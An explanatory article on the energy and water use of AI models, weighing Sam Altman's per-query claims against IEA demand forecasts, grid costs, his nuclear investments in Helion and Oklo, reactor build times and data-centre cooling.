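Competition mathematics allows a fairly close comparison, because every problem has one correct answer. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives contestants three hours for 15 problems. At 100 W, a contestant's body uses 300 Wh in that time, so someone who solves 12 problems uses 25 Wh per correct answer. Yang and Armour ran models on recent AIME problems and divided the total energy, including the energy used on wrong answers, by the number of correct answers. Models that solved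 more than 80% of the problems used 1.5 to 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. These figures include only the chips. Adding 70% for the rest of the server and the data centre, in line with Google's breakdown, gives roughly 2.6 to 85 Wh.

The most efficient models therefore use about a tenth as much energy per correct answer as a very good contestant, and the least efficient use more than three times as much. If only the extra energy used for thinking counts, the contestant uses about 0.25 Wh per correct answer, less than any of the models. Most adults can't be compared this way because they could not solve 12 of these problems in any amount of time.

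Programming is a better guide to paid work, and when a model fails at it, a person usually has to step in. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* reports success rates as well as energy estimates. GPT-5.3-codex solved 81% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69%. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, used only 2.3 Wh per task but solved 25%. Dividing energy per task by success rate gives 36 Wh per solved task for GPT-5.3-codex, 61 Wh for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9 Wh for GPT-4.1-mini, which makes the small model look best.

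That calculation ignores the tasks the small model leaves unsolved. Running it again may not help, because some tasks are simply too hard for it. If a programmer takes over after each failure, the expected energy is:

model's energy + energy of checking + (1 − success rate) × energy of the programmer doing the task

If a programmer needed an hour to do the task, their whole body would use 100 Wh. Ten minutes spent checking the model's work would use about 17 Wh. Both times are assumptions, since the study did not include human programmers.

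| Who tries the task first | Model | Checking | Programmer's share of failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | – | – | – | 100 Wh |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 29 Wh | 17 Wh | 19 Wh | 65 Wh |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 Wh | 17 Wh | 31 Wh | 90 Wh |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2 Wh | 17 Wh | 75 Wh | 94 Wh |

Now the most successful model comes out best, although it uses about 13 times as much energy per task as the smallest. Its advantage over the programmer is about a third, compared with ratios of hundreds or thousands in the studies of writing. The samples were small, with 48 tasks for GPT-5.3-codex, so its true success rate could be from 68 to 90%. An hour of hard thought adds only about 1 Wh to the programmer's energy use, so on the extra-energy measure the agent does much worse unless it also lets the programmer switch off a computer.

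Using more energy doesn't reliably produce a better answer. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate number of tokens and then levelled off, and that the models were poor at predicting how many tokens they would use. Some systems also have models check each other's work. *Tokenomics* (2026) examined one such system on 30 software projects and found that code review used 59% of all tokens.

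A person's checking time matters even more. In the example above, GPT-5.3-codex keeps its energy advantage as long as the programmer can check its work in less than about 31 minutes. The limit is about 16 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 14 for GPT-4.1-mini. If checking takes longer than that, the programmer would have used less energy, on the whole-body measure, by writing the code without the model.

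## Why efficient answers do not settle the question of total demand

Altman told his New Delhi audience that it was fair to be concerned about AI's energy use "not per query, but in total", in Business Today's transcription. That total is growing quickly even though the energy per answer keeps falling. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and expects that figure to roughly double by 2030.

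### Energy per task and the number of tasks

Efficiency and demand are related by a simple formula:

total energy = energy per task × number of tasks

Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per query measures energy per task, not the number of tasks. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, energy use per AI task has recently fallen by a factor of at least ten each year. Yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If both figures described the same work, the number of tasks must have grown about 15-fold in a year (1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15). Major AI companies reported about three times as many active users, so the number of tasks per user would have grown about fivefold.

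This calculation is rough because AI-focused data centres also train models, and because the tenfold improvement applies to a task of fixed difficulty. Many users have moved from short answers to agents that work for an hour, so some of the 15-fold growth is in the difficulty of tasks rather than their number.

Ordinary chat makes up little of the total demand. The IEA estimates that AI text answers would use less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced every conventional internet search. Ten billion searches a day, at a generous estimate of 1 Wh each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, which is under 1% of what data centres use now.

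At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per answer, a trillion ChatGPT answers, about a year's worth, would use 0.34 TWh. That is less than a tenth of the 4 to 5 TWh that OpenAI may have used to serve its users in 2025, based on its reported capacity and the even split between research and service. Images, video, coding agents and business customers probably account for much of the difference, though some of the capacity may have stood idle, and Altman's figure may be too low. In any case, the energy of a typical chatbot answer is a poor guide to how much electricity OpenAI needs.

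### What a model's answer replaces

A model's answer saves energy only if something else stops, or never starts, because of it. Otherwise its electricity is an addition to what people already use:

change in total energy = model's energy − energy of whatever stops + energy of whatever people do instead

The second term shouldn't include the energy used by the person's body, because the body uses nearly as much without the task as with it. The term can include a computer's energy if the owner switches the computer off sooner.

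The largest savings from replacing office work would come from travel and buildings. If AI does eliminate a car commute, the electricity it uses matters little by comparison. A 50 km round trip in a car that burns 7 litres of petrol per 100 km takes about 32 kWh of fuel, enough energy for more than 90,000 average ChatGPT queries or more than ten days of Hausfather's heavy use of a coding agent.

It is much less clear how often that happens. An employee who finishes a report two hours early still drives to work. One who loses the job will probably look for another and commute to that, or stay at home and heat the house during the day. An office uses less energy only when the company gives up some of the space, since one empty desk barely affects the heating. And a company that keeps its staff and produces twice as many reports uses less energy per report but no less in total.

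The better evidence for real savings comes from factories and power grids. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption (the energy that reaches users). That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. AI that optimises production in energy-intensive industries could cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points. These savings would be real because a better-controlled furnace burns less fuel.

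The 13 exajoules is a potential saving, however, and depends on companies overcoming persistent barriers. Energy companies told the agency that their biggest obstacle to using more AI was a lack of digital skills. The saving also has little to do with chatbots, so it is a better argument for using AI in factories than for dismissing concerns about the energy AI uses elsewhere.

AI could also increase energy use by making the economy grow faster. The agency estimates that this extra growth would raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4%, which could cancel the entire 3% saving. It expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than this growth does.

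### How cheaper answers lead to more use

When something becomes cheaper to use, people tend to use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Its extreme form, in which total consumption rises, is the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

Suppose the energy per answer halves. If people ask the same number of questions, total energy use also halves. If they ask 50% more, total use falls by only a quarter, so the rebound cancels half of the expected saving. If they ask more than twice as many, total use rises.

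AI prices have fallen far enough to make a large rebound plausible. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary a lot with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another. Cost is an imperfect measure of energy, because competition and cheaper chips can lower prices without saving electricity. But much of the fall in cost comes from needing less computation for the same result, which also reduces electricity use.

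Spending on computing has still risen. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its computing spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Both companies are using far more computing, even though each unit of computing accomplishes more.

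Most chatbot users pay nothing, so the rebound comes mainly through companies' decisions. When answers become cheaper to produce, a company can afford to offer more of them free, let the model reason for longer by default, or sell agents that were previously too expensive to run. The IEA reports that video, reasoning and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, so even a modest shift towards them can cancel out a large gain in efficiency.

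Rebound explains only part of the growth. People also use AI more because it has become better, and some would have done so even at the old price. The two effects are hard to separate because the same research often makes models both cheaper and more capable.

The shortage of chips is another reason efficiency doesn't reduce the total. If a company has more work than its chips can handle, finishing one answer sooner frees the chip for the next request. Electricity use then depends on how many chips the company has and how much power each draws. Halving the energy per answer roughly doubles the number of answers and leaves electricity use about the same. The IEA similarly bases its forecasts on server shipments, and expects annual shipments of AI chips to be 2.2 times as high in 2030 as in 2025. Efficiency would lower the total if demand for answers levelled off and companies bought fewer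 chips as a result.

Efficiency has kept data-centre electricity use in check before. Eric Masanet, an energy researcher, and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centres did about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity. A forecast made in 2010 from the growth in computing alone would have been far too high. But much of the gain came from moving work out of small, poorly used server rooms into large, efficient data centres, which companies can do only once. AI use also seems to be growing much faster than computing did then.

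### Current totals and forecasts

The IEA's projection from spring 2026 has data centres using 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. By November, its *World Energy Outlook 2026* had a slightly higher figure of about 1,000 TWh, as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports. That figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which reflects the policies governments have adopted or announced. In the spring projection, AI-focused data centres account for about two thirds of the increase:

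| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | 150 TWh | 465 TWh |
| Other data centres | 335 TWh | 485 TWh |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7%. Consumption rose by 3%, or about 830 TWh, and data centres made up a larger share of that growth, at about 70 TWh, or 8%. Most new demand came from other sources, including industry, appliances, air conditioning and electric vehicles.

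For another sense of scale, the total can be compared with the food energy used by everyone alive:

8.2 billion people × 100 W × 8,766 hours ≈ 7,200 TWh a year

Data centres used about a fifteenth as much as that in 2025, and at 1,000 TWh they would use about a seventh. The comparison with brains is closer. At 20 W each, the world's brains use about 1,440 TWh a year, so data centres in 2030 would use about 70% as much energy as every human brain combined. (Those data centres will also be streaming films and storing email, and electricity takes more fuel to supply than the same amount of food energy contains.)

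The yearly increases are even closer. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, which adds roughly 60 TWh of food energy, slightly less than the 70 TWh of electricity that data centres added in 2025. The data centres' electricity comes on top of that food energy.

The forecasts could be wrong in either direction. In its most aggressive 2025 scenario, the IEA projected that data-centre consumption would triple by 2030. It now thinks such rapid growth is less likely in the near term because of shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections, but that growth could be faster after 2030.

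Carbon emissions from data centres should rise more slowly than their electricity use. The agency forecasts that emissions will rise 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*), which implies that each kilowatt-hour will produce about a sixth less carbon dioxide than it does now.

### Grid connections and household bills

Data centres use 1.7% of the world's electricity, but their share varies greatly from place to place. In some American states and metropolitan areas where many data centres are clustered, they use 20 to 30%. Utilities there need enough power stations and transmission lines to supply them, whatever the global share.

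Texas shows how difficult the planning can be. In December 2024, large electricity users, about three quarters of them data centres, were asking the state's grid operator for connections totalling 63 GW. By January 2026, the requests exceeded 230 GW, though the state's record peak demand was 85 GW. Developers will not build all of these projects, so the grid operator has to guess which ones are serious. If it overestimates demand, other customers may have to pay for lines and power stations that nobody needs.

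The IEA points out that a large, steady new customer can lower electricity prices by sharing the fixed costs in a region with spare power stations and lines. If supply is already tight, that customer can make everyone's electricity more expensive.

The best-documented case of higher bills comes from PJM, the grid operator for about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers. For the year beginning in June 2025, the auction price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion.

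PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the result without existing and expected data centres and found that the total would have been about $9.3 billion lower. Spread evenly, that is about $140 a year for each person in the region, although businesses, including the data centres themselves, pay much of it.

The $9.3 billion partly reflects how tight supply was. Old power stations were closing, new ones were slow to connect, and PJM had changed how it rates the reliability of each plant. Removing any equally large group of customers would therefore also have lowered the price sharply. But data centres were the fastest-growing part of demand, so it seems reasonable to attribute much of the increase to them. The monitor did not separate AI from other computing.

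Regulators can limit the effect on households whether an AI answer uses 0.3 Wh or 30 Wh. They can charge data centres for the lines and power stations built to serve them, and offer faster connections to those that agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power.

### What companies must disclose

Ammon News' *Sam Altman would like remind you* states that technology companies are not legally required to disclose how much energy and water they use. This is broadly true under US federal law but not in the European Union.

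Large American companies publish some figures voluntarily, usually as company-wide totals. California's SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state to report their greenhouse-gas emissions, including those from the electricity they buy. Readers can't work out from these reports how much electricity a particular AI model used.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and other measures to a European database every year. The public sees mostly aggregated figures, because the rules keep the data for individual sites confidential. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this to regulators on request but need not publish it, and developers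 of some open models are exempt.

Chen (2025), in *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030*, notes that data centres collect and report limited data on their energy use. Even the IEA had to start from water-use figures to estimate the electricity used by Amazon's data centres, which are among the largest in the world. Companies such as OpenAI and Google have published the energy used by a typical query, but they don't say how they divide their electricity between chat, video, agents and training. Without that breakdown, outsiders can check Altman's claim about a single answer much more easily than they can investigate total energy use, which he called a fair concern.

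## The call for nuclear, wind and solar power

Altman called for cleaner electricity to meet the growth in total demand. "We need to move toward nuclear, or wind, or solar [energy] very quickly", he said, in Quiroz-Gutierrez's transcription. He gave no amounts or dates, and he did not mention natural gas, which many new AI data centres burn, including OpenAI's own site in Texas. Reactors suit data centres well, but hardly any new ones can start in the United States before 2030. Wind and solar farms are much quicker to build, but they need storage or backup to run a data centre on windless nights.

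### Altman's stakes in Helion and Oklo

Altman has promoted nuclear power more than wind or solar. At Davos in January 2024, he said that AI would need an energy breakthrough, and suggested fusion or much cheaper solar power with storage. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York*, calls nuclear Altman's favourite source. Altman has also invested heavily in two nuclear companies, Oklo and Helion. Oklo is developing small reactors that use fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, as all existing nuclear power stations do. Helion is working on fusion, the joining of light atoms, which no company has yet shown can produce commercially viable power.

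The Helion stake is much the larger of the two that are publicly known. Altman first invested in 2015, when he also became chairman, and put in $375 million more in 2021. He confirmed that he owned about a third of the company in May 2026, under cross-examination in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to GeekWire. His stake was worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025. In June 2026 a new funding round valued Helion at $15.5 billion, nearly three times its previous valuation (Mathur (2026), *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). If Altman kept all his shares, they would now be worth over $4 billion.

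Altman was still Helion's chairman when he spoke in New Delhi. He left the board a month later, on 23 March, as Helion and OpenAI began to explore working together "at significant scale", according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). In a statement quoted by Business Today (2026), he said he would keep his financial interest in Helion and stay out of the negotiations.

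OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024 and a second in March 2026. Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, and that the 2024 agreement gave it the opportunity to do so later. He also said he was "recused from it on both sides". But Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for the deal. His recusal therefore covered the decision and final terms, but not the original suggestion. The House Oversight Committee has asked him for documents on how OpenAI handles such conflicts.

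OpenAI and Helion have discussed a far larger deal. *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*, a Next Web article citing a single-source Axios report, puts it at 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035. Helion's reactors are meant to produce about 50 MW each, so the first target would take about 100 of them. Helion has one plant under construction, which is supposed to supply Microsoft from 2028. In September, Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company was hedging on when it would sell electricity. Fusion may still work, but it would be unwise to count on any power from it this decade.

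Altman's ties to Oklo are looser. He became its chairman in 2015, according to Fortune (2026), and in 2024 the company went public by merging with AltC, a shell company he had co-founded. Oklo's *Proxy Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, records that he resigned from the board on 22 April 2025. *Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo* (Dalton, 2025) explains that he left to avoid a conflict of interest before supply talks with OpenAI.

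No such deal appears in the proxy statement, which covers transactions with Oklo's directors and large shareholders from January 2025 to April 2026. The filing doesn't list Altman as an owner of more than 5% of the shares, so he held fewer than about 8.7 million, if any. Oklo's best-known data-centre customer is Meta.

Altman stands to gain if governments and technology companies spend more on nuclear power, and listeners in New Delhi would have been better informed if he had said so. His interest doesn't make the recommendation wrong, however. He invested in nuclear power years before ChatGPT existed, and he also recommended wind and solar, which compete with both companies. (He has a stake in a solar start-up, Exowatt, but Fortune (2024) puts it at less than $20 million.)

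### Why a data centre suits a reactor

Nuclear power appeals to AI companies mainly because it is firm, meaning it is available at any hour and in any weather. A large data centre uses electricity day and night, and its owner loses money whenever expensive chips stand idle.

Reactors also produce electricity most cheaply when they run constantly, because most of the cost is in building the plant and little is in uranium. A reactor running at half power saves little money and has half as much electricity to sell, so each unit costs nearly twice as much. A gas plant saves most of its fuel bill when it slows down. A customer that uses the same amount of electricity day and night is therefore worth more to the owner of a reactor than to the owner of a gas plant.

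Nuclear reactors usually shut down for a few weeks every 18 months to two years to refuel, and they sometimes shut down unexpectedly. A data centre with a single reactor would therefore need a grid connection or another power source.

People often compare reactors with wind and solar farms by capacity, which can be misleading. Capacity is the most power a station can produce at one moment, in watts. The energy it produces over a year also depends on its capacity factor, which is its actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Reactors averaged 83.7% in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Solar farms typically reach 10 to 25%, and onshore wind farms 25 to 40%.

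The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* reports that the world added about 793 GW of solar and wind capacity in 2025 and only 4.4 GW of nuclear, a ratio of 180 to one. If the new solar and wind capacity has an average capacity factor of about 15%, the ratio in energy produced is closer to 30 to one. The solar and wind farms added in 2025 would then produce about 1,000 TWh a year, roughly twice the growth in data-centre demand forecast for 2025 to 2030.

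### Running a data centre on wind and solar

The difficulty is supplying that energy when data centres need it. In a sunny place, where solar panels have a capacity factor of 25%, a data centre that draws a steady 1 GW would need 4 GW of panels to produce enough energy over the year. The panels would produce far too much at noon and nothing at midnight, so the data centre would also need at least 14 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW for 14 hours or more.

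In Abu Dhabi, the state-owned developer Masdar is building a similar plant, with 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries, to supply 1 GW around the clock. It expects to finish in 2027 at a cost of about $6 billion. If the plant works as planned, it will show that solar with storage can supply constant power in a desert.

Storing enough power is harder in cloudier countries. Couture and van de Wiel (2026), in *The Nuclear Renaissance*, list dark, windless winter days among the main arguments for nuclear power in northern economies. Running the same data centre through five such days would require 120 GWh of storage, over six times as much as Masdar is building. At about $125 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost $15 billion and be largely unused for most of the year.

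In practice, no one would cover those days with batteries alone. A data centre on the grid can draw on wind farms in another region, hydroelectric dams or gas plants, and it can postpone some work, such as a training run, when power is short. So wind, solar and batteries can supply most of a data centre's electricity in many places, and firm power is most valuable for the last 10 or 20%.

Companies' claims about renewable energy can hide their use of fossil fuels. Many technology firms say they match their electricity use with renewables if they buy as much renewable electricity over a year as they use. A data centre can meet that standard by buying more solar power than it uses at noon, while running on gas every night.

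### Sixty-five reactors

A reactor with a capacity of 1 GW that runs 90% of the time produces:

1 GW × 8,766 hours × 0.9 ≈ 7,900 GWh = 7.9 TWh a year

The forecasts for 2030 imply that data centres will use about 515 TWh a year more than in 2025. Supplying all the growth from reactors would therefore take:

515 TWh ÷ 7.9 TWh ≈ 65 reactors

At the world's average capacity factor of 83.7%, it would take 70 reactors to meet the growth in data-centre demand. The World Nuclear Association expects 54 GW of reactors now under construction to start by 2030. Together they would produce about 400 TWh a year, which is less than that growth. Many are in China, and governments and utilities ordered them to meet other demand. Some older reactors will also close by then. In 2025 the world's nuclear output rose by 35 TWh, half the increase in electricity use at data centres.

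### Testing "very quickly"

Reactors that joined the grid in 2025 took between 62 months (Zhangzhou 2 in China) and 163 months (Rajasthan 7 in India) to build, according to the World Nuclear Association. The latest large reactors in the United States, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, took just over ten years each. If builders had poured the first concrete on the day Altman spoke, a reactor built at Zhangzhou's pace would start up in April 2031, one at Vogtle's pace in early 2036 and one at Rajasthan's in September 2039. These dates exclude the years needed to choose a site and get a licence.

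Costs vary even more. The two Vogtle reactors, with 2.2 GW of capacity, cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original budget. That is about $16 billion per GW, compared with roughly $3 billion for Chinese reactors. If the owner repays the construction cost over 40 years at 7% interest, it comes to about $150 per megawatt-hour for Vogtle and under $30 for the Chinese reactors, before fuel and staff. The World Nuclear Association attributes China's speed to building standard designs in series, which American companies have not done for decades.

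Delay probably matters more to AI companies than the price of electricity. Roytburg puts OpenAI's planned spending at $850 billion for 17 GW of data centres, or $50 billion per GW. A company that spends that much can afford expensive electricity but can't wait ten years for it.

### Small reactors

Small modular reactors (SMRs) are supposed to solve both problems. Each produces up to about 300 MW. Their developers plan to make much of each reactor in a factory, so that later units become quicker and cheaper to build. Only Russia and China have SMRs that supply electricity today.

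American nuclear developers have made some progress. On 30 September 2026, World Nuclear News reported that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had issued its first construction permit for the 300 MW BWRX-300 reactor, at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River site. Oklo plans a 1.2 GW campus for Meta in southern Ohio, which would need 16 of its 75 MW reactors. Oklo (2026) describes the work for 2026 as site development and pre-construction.

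Nobody yet knows whether factory production will make small reactors cheap. WISE (2025), an anti-nuclear group, says the few existing estimates all show them costing more per unit of capacity than large reactors. Ontario has budgeted C$20.9 billion for four BWRX-300s, or roughly US$12.5 billion per GW. That is less than Vogtle's final cost, but Ontario's figure is still a forecast. *SMR* (Eder, 2026), a German engineering journalist's account of the latest *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, describes the expansion of small reactors as stalling.

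### What has changed since Chien's estimate

In September 2025 the computer scientist Andrew Chien told Roytburg that, as far as he knew, less than 1 GW of nuclear power could join the grid before 2030. "So when you hear 17 gigawatts, the numbers just don't match up", he said.

Chien's figure now looks low, because owners are reopening closed nuclear plants. Constellation plans to restart the 0.8 GW Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, in late 2027 to supply Microsoft. A month after Chien's estimate, Google agreed to buy power from the 0.6 GW Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, due to restart in 2029. Holtec has been preparing to restart the 0.8 GW Palisades plant in Michigan, but missed its original target of late 2025. The three plants total 2.2 GW, more than twice Chien's figure but only about an eighth of OpenAI's 17 GW. Few other closed American plants are intact enough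 to reopen.

Couture and van de Wiel list the main nuclear agreements that four large technology companies have signed:

| Company | Source of the power | Size | Supply from | New supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Crane restart | 0.8 GW | Late 2027 | Yes |
| Google | Duane Arnold restart | 0.6 GW | 2029 | Yes |
| Google | Kairos Power small reactors | 0.5 GW by 2035 | 2030s | Yes |
| Amazon | Susquehanna, an operating plant | 1.9 GW | 2029 | No |
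| Amazon | X-energy small reactors | Target of 5 GW by 2039 | 2030s | Yes |
| Meta | Clinton and Vistra's operating plants; TerraPower and Oklo small reactors | Up to 6.6 GW by 2035 in all | 2027 for the plants, 2030s for the small reactors | Mostly the small reactors |

None of the companies has disclosed a price. The new reactors in the table are all due in the 2030s, and the restarts are the only entirely new supply before then. When Amazon buys power from an operating plant, the plant produces no more than before, and its former customers must get their electricity elsewhere, quite possibly from gas. Such a contract does add supply if the plant would otherwise have closed, or if the money pays for upgrades that raise its output.

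### What AI data centres run on today

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that coal supplied about 30% of the electricity that data centres used worldwide, renewables 27%, gas 26% and nuclear 15%. In the United States, gas supplied the largest share, over 40%. Chien expected wind, solar, gas and new kinds of storage to supply most of the growth in the near term.

OpenAI's first large site, in Abilene, Texas, takes power from a regional grid with a lot of wind and solar as well as gas. Its developer, Crusoe, also planned about 360 MW of gas turbines on site. Visiting in September 2025, Altman acknowledged that the data centre was burning gas and said he hoped OpenAI's larger building programme would rely on many other sources in the long run. At another OpenAI site, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, the developers planned to generate electricity from gas on site instead of waiting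 for the grid.

Developers choose gas mainly for speed. Small gas turbines, if a developer can get them, can be running within a year or two, while a grid connection may take much longer. Gas can also supply power whenever it is needed, and American gas is cheap. But manufacturers of the largest turbines now have waiting lists of several years, so gas is losing some of its advantage over solar farms and batteries.

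Separately from Altman's own financial interests in energy, OpenAI holds warrants (rights to buy shares) worth $5.5 billion in SB Energy, a SoftBank group developer, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports. SB Energy has contracts for nearly 9 GW of data centres, with about 0.8 GW under construction and none operating. Its revenue so far comes mostly from renewable energy, but it is due to run a 9.2 GW gas plant in southern Ohio, which the US government announced in the same week as Altman's interview.

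### India's nuclear plans

Altman made his call in India, where parliament had passed the SHANTI Act in December 2025. The act allows private companies to build, own and operate nuclear power stations, which only state-controlled companies could do before. It also loosened liability rules that had discouraged foreign suppliers.

India's government wants 100 GW of nuclear capacity by 2047, up from just under 9 GW now. India would have to add more than 4 GW a year on average, about as much nuclear capacity as the whole world connected to the grid in 2025. The Rajasthan 7 reactor took 163 months to build, which suggests that India would have to build much faster.

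India also shows the gap between capacity and energy. Non-fossil sources passed half of its generating capacity in 2025, but coal still produces around 70% of its electricity. During the summit, OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of the Tata group's data-centre business, starting with 100 MW and possibly growing to 1 GW. Unless Tata arranges a cleaner supply, much of that power will come from coal.

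### Whether AI will pay for clean power or prolong gas

Advocates of nuclear power see AI companies as the customers the industry has lacked. A reactor's owner has to borrow billions of dollars years before selling any electricity, and lenders are more willing if a rich company has promised to buy the output for decades. Oklo argues that large users can finance their own clean power this way without shifting the costs onto households. If the first few small reactors are expensive, technology companies could pay the extra cost, and later buyers would benefit from what the builders learned.

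Crane is the best evidence for this. Its owner closed it in 2019 because it was losing money, and Constellation is now spending about $1.6 billion to reopen it because Microsoft signed a 20-year contract. But Crane is an existing reactor with a proven design, so it is weaker evidence that contracts can bring untested designs to market. Couture and van de Wiel also note that earlier waves of enthusiasm for nuclear power produced little.

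Among critics, WISE calls building small reactors for data centres "incoherent", because the data centres need power soon and the reactors will take many years. Green (2026) notes in *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* that nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell to 8.8% in 2025, about half its peak in 1996. Another worry is that plans for future reactors make today's gas plants look temporary. A 1 GW gas-powered data centre emits roughly 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so a ten-year wait for a reactor would mean about 35 million tonnes. The gas plant could also keep running for decades afterwards, since its owner would already have paid for it.

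Chien complained in 2025 that companies had promised clean data centres but probably could not deliver them while AI was growing so quickly. He wanted the public to "hold their feet to the fire".

The critics seem right about this decade. Altman's "very quickly" is realistic for solar farms, batteries and, in many places, wind, but not for new American reactors. The advocates' case for the 2030s is reasonable if the companies sign binding contracts, pay for plants that would not otherwise run, and set dates to stop using gas. Microsoft has met the first two conditions at Crane. Altman testified that OpenAI had not bought any power from Helion by May 2026.

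## How much water a ChatGPT answer uses

An ordinary ChatGPT answer probably uses between a third of a millilitre and two millilitres of water, depending mainly on whether the estimate counts the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. Altman was therefore right to reject the claim of 17 gallons (64 litres) per query. He also claimed that data centres no longer use evaporative cooling, which is true of some new sites but not of the industry as a whole. His own figures suggest that it wasn't true of ChatGPT in 2025.

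### Where the water goes

A site withdraws water when it takes it from a river, an aquifer or the public supply, and consumes the part it doesn't return, usually because that water evaporates. American power stations withdraw about 44 litres per kilowatt-hour generated but consume only about 3.1, according to *Making AI Less 'Thirsty'* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), so an estimate can change 14-fold depending on which it counts. The figures below are for water consumed unless otherwise noted.

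A data centre uses water on site, mostly for cooling, and power stations use more to generate its electricity.

Nearly all the electricity that reaches a chip turns into heat, which the data centre has to move outdoors. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes how a conventional site with evaporative cooling does this:

1. Air or liquid flows past the chips and absorbs their heat.
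2. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a second loop of chilled water, which carries it to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine.
3. The chiller moves the heat into a third loop, which runs to a cooling tower outside.
4. The tower sprays the warm water downwards while air rises through it. Some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away, and the rest returns to the chiller.
5. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator regularly drains some of it and adds fresh water.

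With good-quality water, about 80% of what a tower takes in evaporates.

In a closed loop, the same water circulates through sealed pipes. To avoid evaporation altogether, a data centre also needs a dry cooler instead of a cooling tower. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air across pipes of hot liquid. The site then needs water only to fill and occasionally flush the pipes, plus small amounts for staff and for keeping the air humid.

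Masanet warns that "closed-loop" doesn't mean "zero-water", because a site can circulate sealed water past its chips and still evaporate water outside. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a new data centre that recirculates water around its servers. Its owner has still reserved up to 8 million gallons a day from the public supply for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

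Dry cooling saves water but usually takes more electricity. Technology companies report that water-cooled data centres can use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The difference over a whole year is smaller. Han and colleagues compare two of one company's sites in Nevada and find that the one that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6 to 10% more electricity for each unit that reaches its computers.

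Suppose a data center evaporates 1.15 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour its servers use, and dry cooling would eliminate that evaporation but raise the site's electricity use by 10%. Power stations would then consume about 0.3 litres more per server kilowatt-hour, in addition to the 3.1 litres they already consume. The total would fall by only about a fifth, from roughly 4.3 litres to 3.4. But the extra 0.3 litres might come from a different river basin, as *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out, and that basin could be drier.

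New AI hardware may weaken this trade-off. Masanet calculates that if 45°C liquid can cool the chips, a dry cooler needs no chiller until the outside air reaches about 40°C.

### Testing the 17 gallons

In June 2025 Altman said an average query uses 0.000085 gallons of water, or 0.32 millilitres (mL). The 17-gallon figure is 200,000 times larger. Cooling could not use that much water per query, because evaporating 17 gallons (64 litres) removes about 44 kWh of heat. A query would have to use about 44 kWh of electricity to produce that heat, which is more than an average American home uses in a day and about 130,000 times Altman's figure for the energy used by a query.

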